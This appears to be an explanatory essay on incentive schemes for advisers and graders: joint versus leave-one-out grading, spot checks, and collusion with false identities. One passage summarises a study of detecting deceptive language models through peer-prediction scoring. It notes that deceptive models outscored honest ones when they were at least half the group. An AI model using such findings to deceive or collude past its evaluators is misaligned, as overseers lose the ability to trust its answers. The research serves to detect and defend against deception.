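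A firm that has never defined a reference label can create one by grading the same work again with a randomly drawn stand-in report. Della Penna proves that leakage measured this way is at most twice the leakage under the best possible reference. Every arrangement therefore counts as approximately separated, with some measurable amount of leakage. But a model that always leans towards migration would do so with the stand-in report too, so the measured leakage would be zero even if bad advice earned as much as good advice. The bias would instead make m smaller.

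### Grading advisers against one another

A firm with many advisers might pay them all according to whether their joint decision was right. Each adviser then has less reason to be careful as the number of advisers grows, because one report rarely changes the result.

In the date format example, the firm needs to know whether the database and the new platform use the same format. Suppose several advisers inspect each system, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The firm accepts the majority view on each system and compares the two. One adviser's report changes the result only if the others who inspected the same system are evenly split. With five advisers per system, the probability of this is 6 × (0.7 × 0.3)², or about 0.26. With 21, it is about 0.03.

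If pay depends only on the joint answer and the truth, and the highest and lowest possible pay differ by 1, these probabilities are upper limits on what an adviser can lose by lying. The actual loss may be much smaller. If everyone gets 1 when the joint answer is right and 0 otherwise, lying lowers an adviser's expected pay by about 0.07 with five advisers per system and 0.01 with 21.

Della Penna compares this with leave-one-out grading, in which each adviser gets 1 if he agrees with the majority of the others who inspected the same system. A coin toss settles ties. His own report has no influence on the label, so there is no leakage. If μ is the chance that the others' majority is right, an honest report earns

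(2 × 0.7 − 1)(2μ − 1)

more than a false one.

| Advisers per system | Most that a lie can cost when pay depends on the joint decision | What a lie costs under leave-one-out grading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Joint grading gets weaker as advisers are added, but leave-one-out grading gets stronger, because the majority of the other advisers is right more often. It is right 78% of the time with five advisers per system and 97% of the time with 21.

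Della Penna concludes that joint grading needs exponentially larger stakes to outweigh a fixed outside gain. This holds if someone pays the adviser for the report itself, whatever the firm decides. But an adviser who profits only if the decision changes is also unlikely to be the one who changes it, so his expected gain shrinks at the same rate.

Weak incentives matter more when inspecting a system takes effort. Suppose inspecting must raise an adviser's pay by at least 0.05 to be worth the effort. Under joint grading with 21 advisers per system, it raises his pay by at most 0.03, so he would rather guess. Under leave-one-out grading, it raises his pay by about 0.19 if the others report honestly.

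That proviso is important because the advisers could all skip the inspection and report "format 1". They would always agree and always get 1, while honest inspectors agree with the others only 69% of the time even in the larger group. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that no general-purpose scheme that relies only on the participants' reports can guarantee that honest effort is always the best-paid arrangement for all of them. Students who grade one another's essays, for example, could coordinate on length or grammar without reading the arguments.

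Gao and colleagues recommend random checks by a trusted grader, with a flat payment whenever there is no check. In the date-format example, checking slightly more than a quarter of the reports is enough to make inspecting worthwhile. An adviser who inspects is right 70% of the time instead of 50%, so at a check rate of one quarter, inspecting raises his expected pay by 0.05, which equals his cost of inspecting. This works whatever the other advisers do. If the firm instead paid for agreement with other advisers in the unchecked cases, and all the others reported "format 1", it would need to check about 79% of the reports, rather than just over a quarter, before inspecting was worthwhile.

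Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that this conclusion depends on the setting. Gao and colleagues let participants choose only between high and low effort. When people can instead vary their effort gradually and compete for prizes, comparing them with one another can motivate them about as well as checking 20% of their tasks, provided that they are already working fairly hard. But Xu and colleagues assume that people truthfully report what they observe, so their result doesn't show that peer grading prevents coordinated lies.

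*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It scores each model's answer by how much it helps another model predict the remaining participants' answers. In the experiments, ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while this method worked even when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the predicting model. Using the score as a training reward also restored most of the accuracy a model had lost from training on deceptive answers.

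The method has weaknesses that matter for advice. Its scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but fell with accuracy in general knowledge (−0.56). In one test with four participants, deceptive models scored better than honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive. In a similar test, the method worked better with a smaller predicting model. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is best for a participant when the others are honest, but their theorems do not cover participants who collude.

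### Collusion, false identities and missing experiments

Leave-one-out grading also depends on the firm knowing who its advisers are. Suppose one person secretly controls three of the five who report on the database, and all three always report "format 1". They decide the majority without inspecting anything. Each of them also agrees with the majority of the other four about 86% of the time, compared with 61% for an honest adviser in an honest group. Della Penna acknowledges that separating each named adviser from his own grade does not protect against this, or against separate advisers who agree to support one another's reports.

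The separation also does not correct a badly stated objective. A perfectly fair grader can keep rewarding advice that ignores whatever the firm forgot to include in the objective.

Della Penna's paper is a single-author preprint with mathematical results and no experiments. The main bound follows from a short argument that a reader can check, and the limits on stakes and audits follow directly from it. It is less clear whether firms can estimate m, D and ε well enough to use them. An adviser has reason to hide his outside gain, and m depends on the most tempting lie, which the firm may not have thought of. Della Penna conjectures but does not prove the broader claim that any suitably robust advice system can be rebuilt in this separated form with nearly the same decisions, payments and explanations.

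Della Penna proposes testing the bound directly by holding the decision fixed, revealing more and more of a report to its grader, and measuring how quickly the advantage of honest advice falls. A firm could run a small version of this experiment on its own grader, using old cases whose outcomes it already knows.
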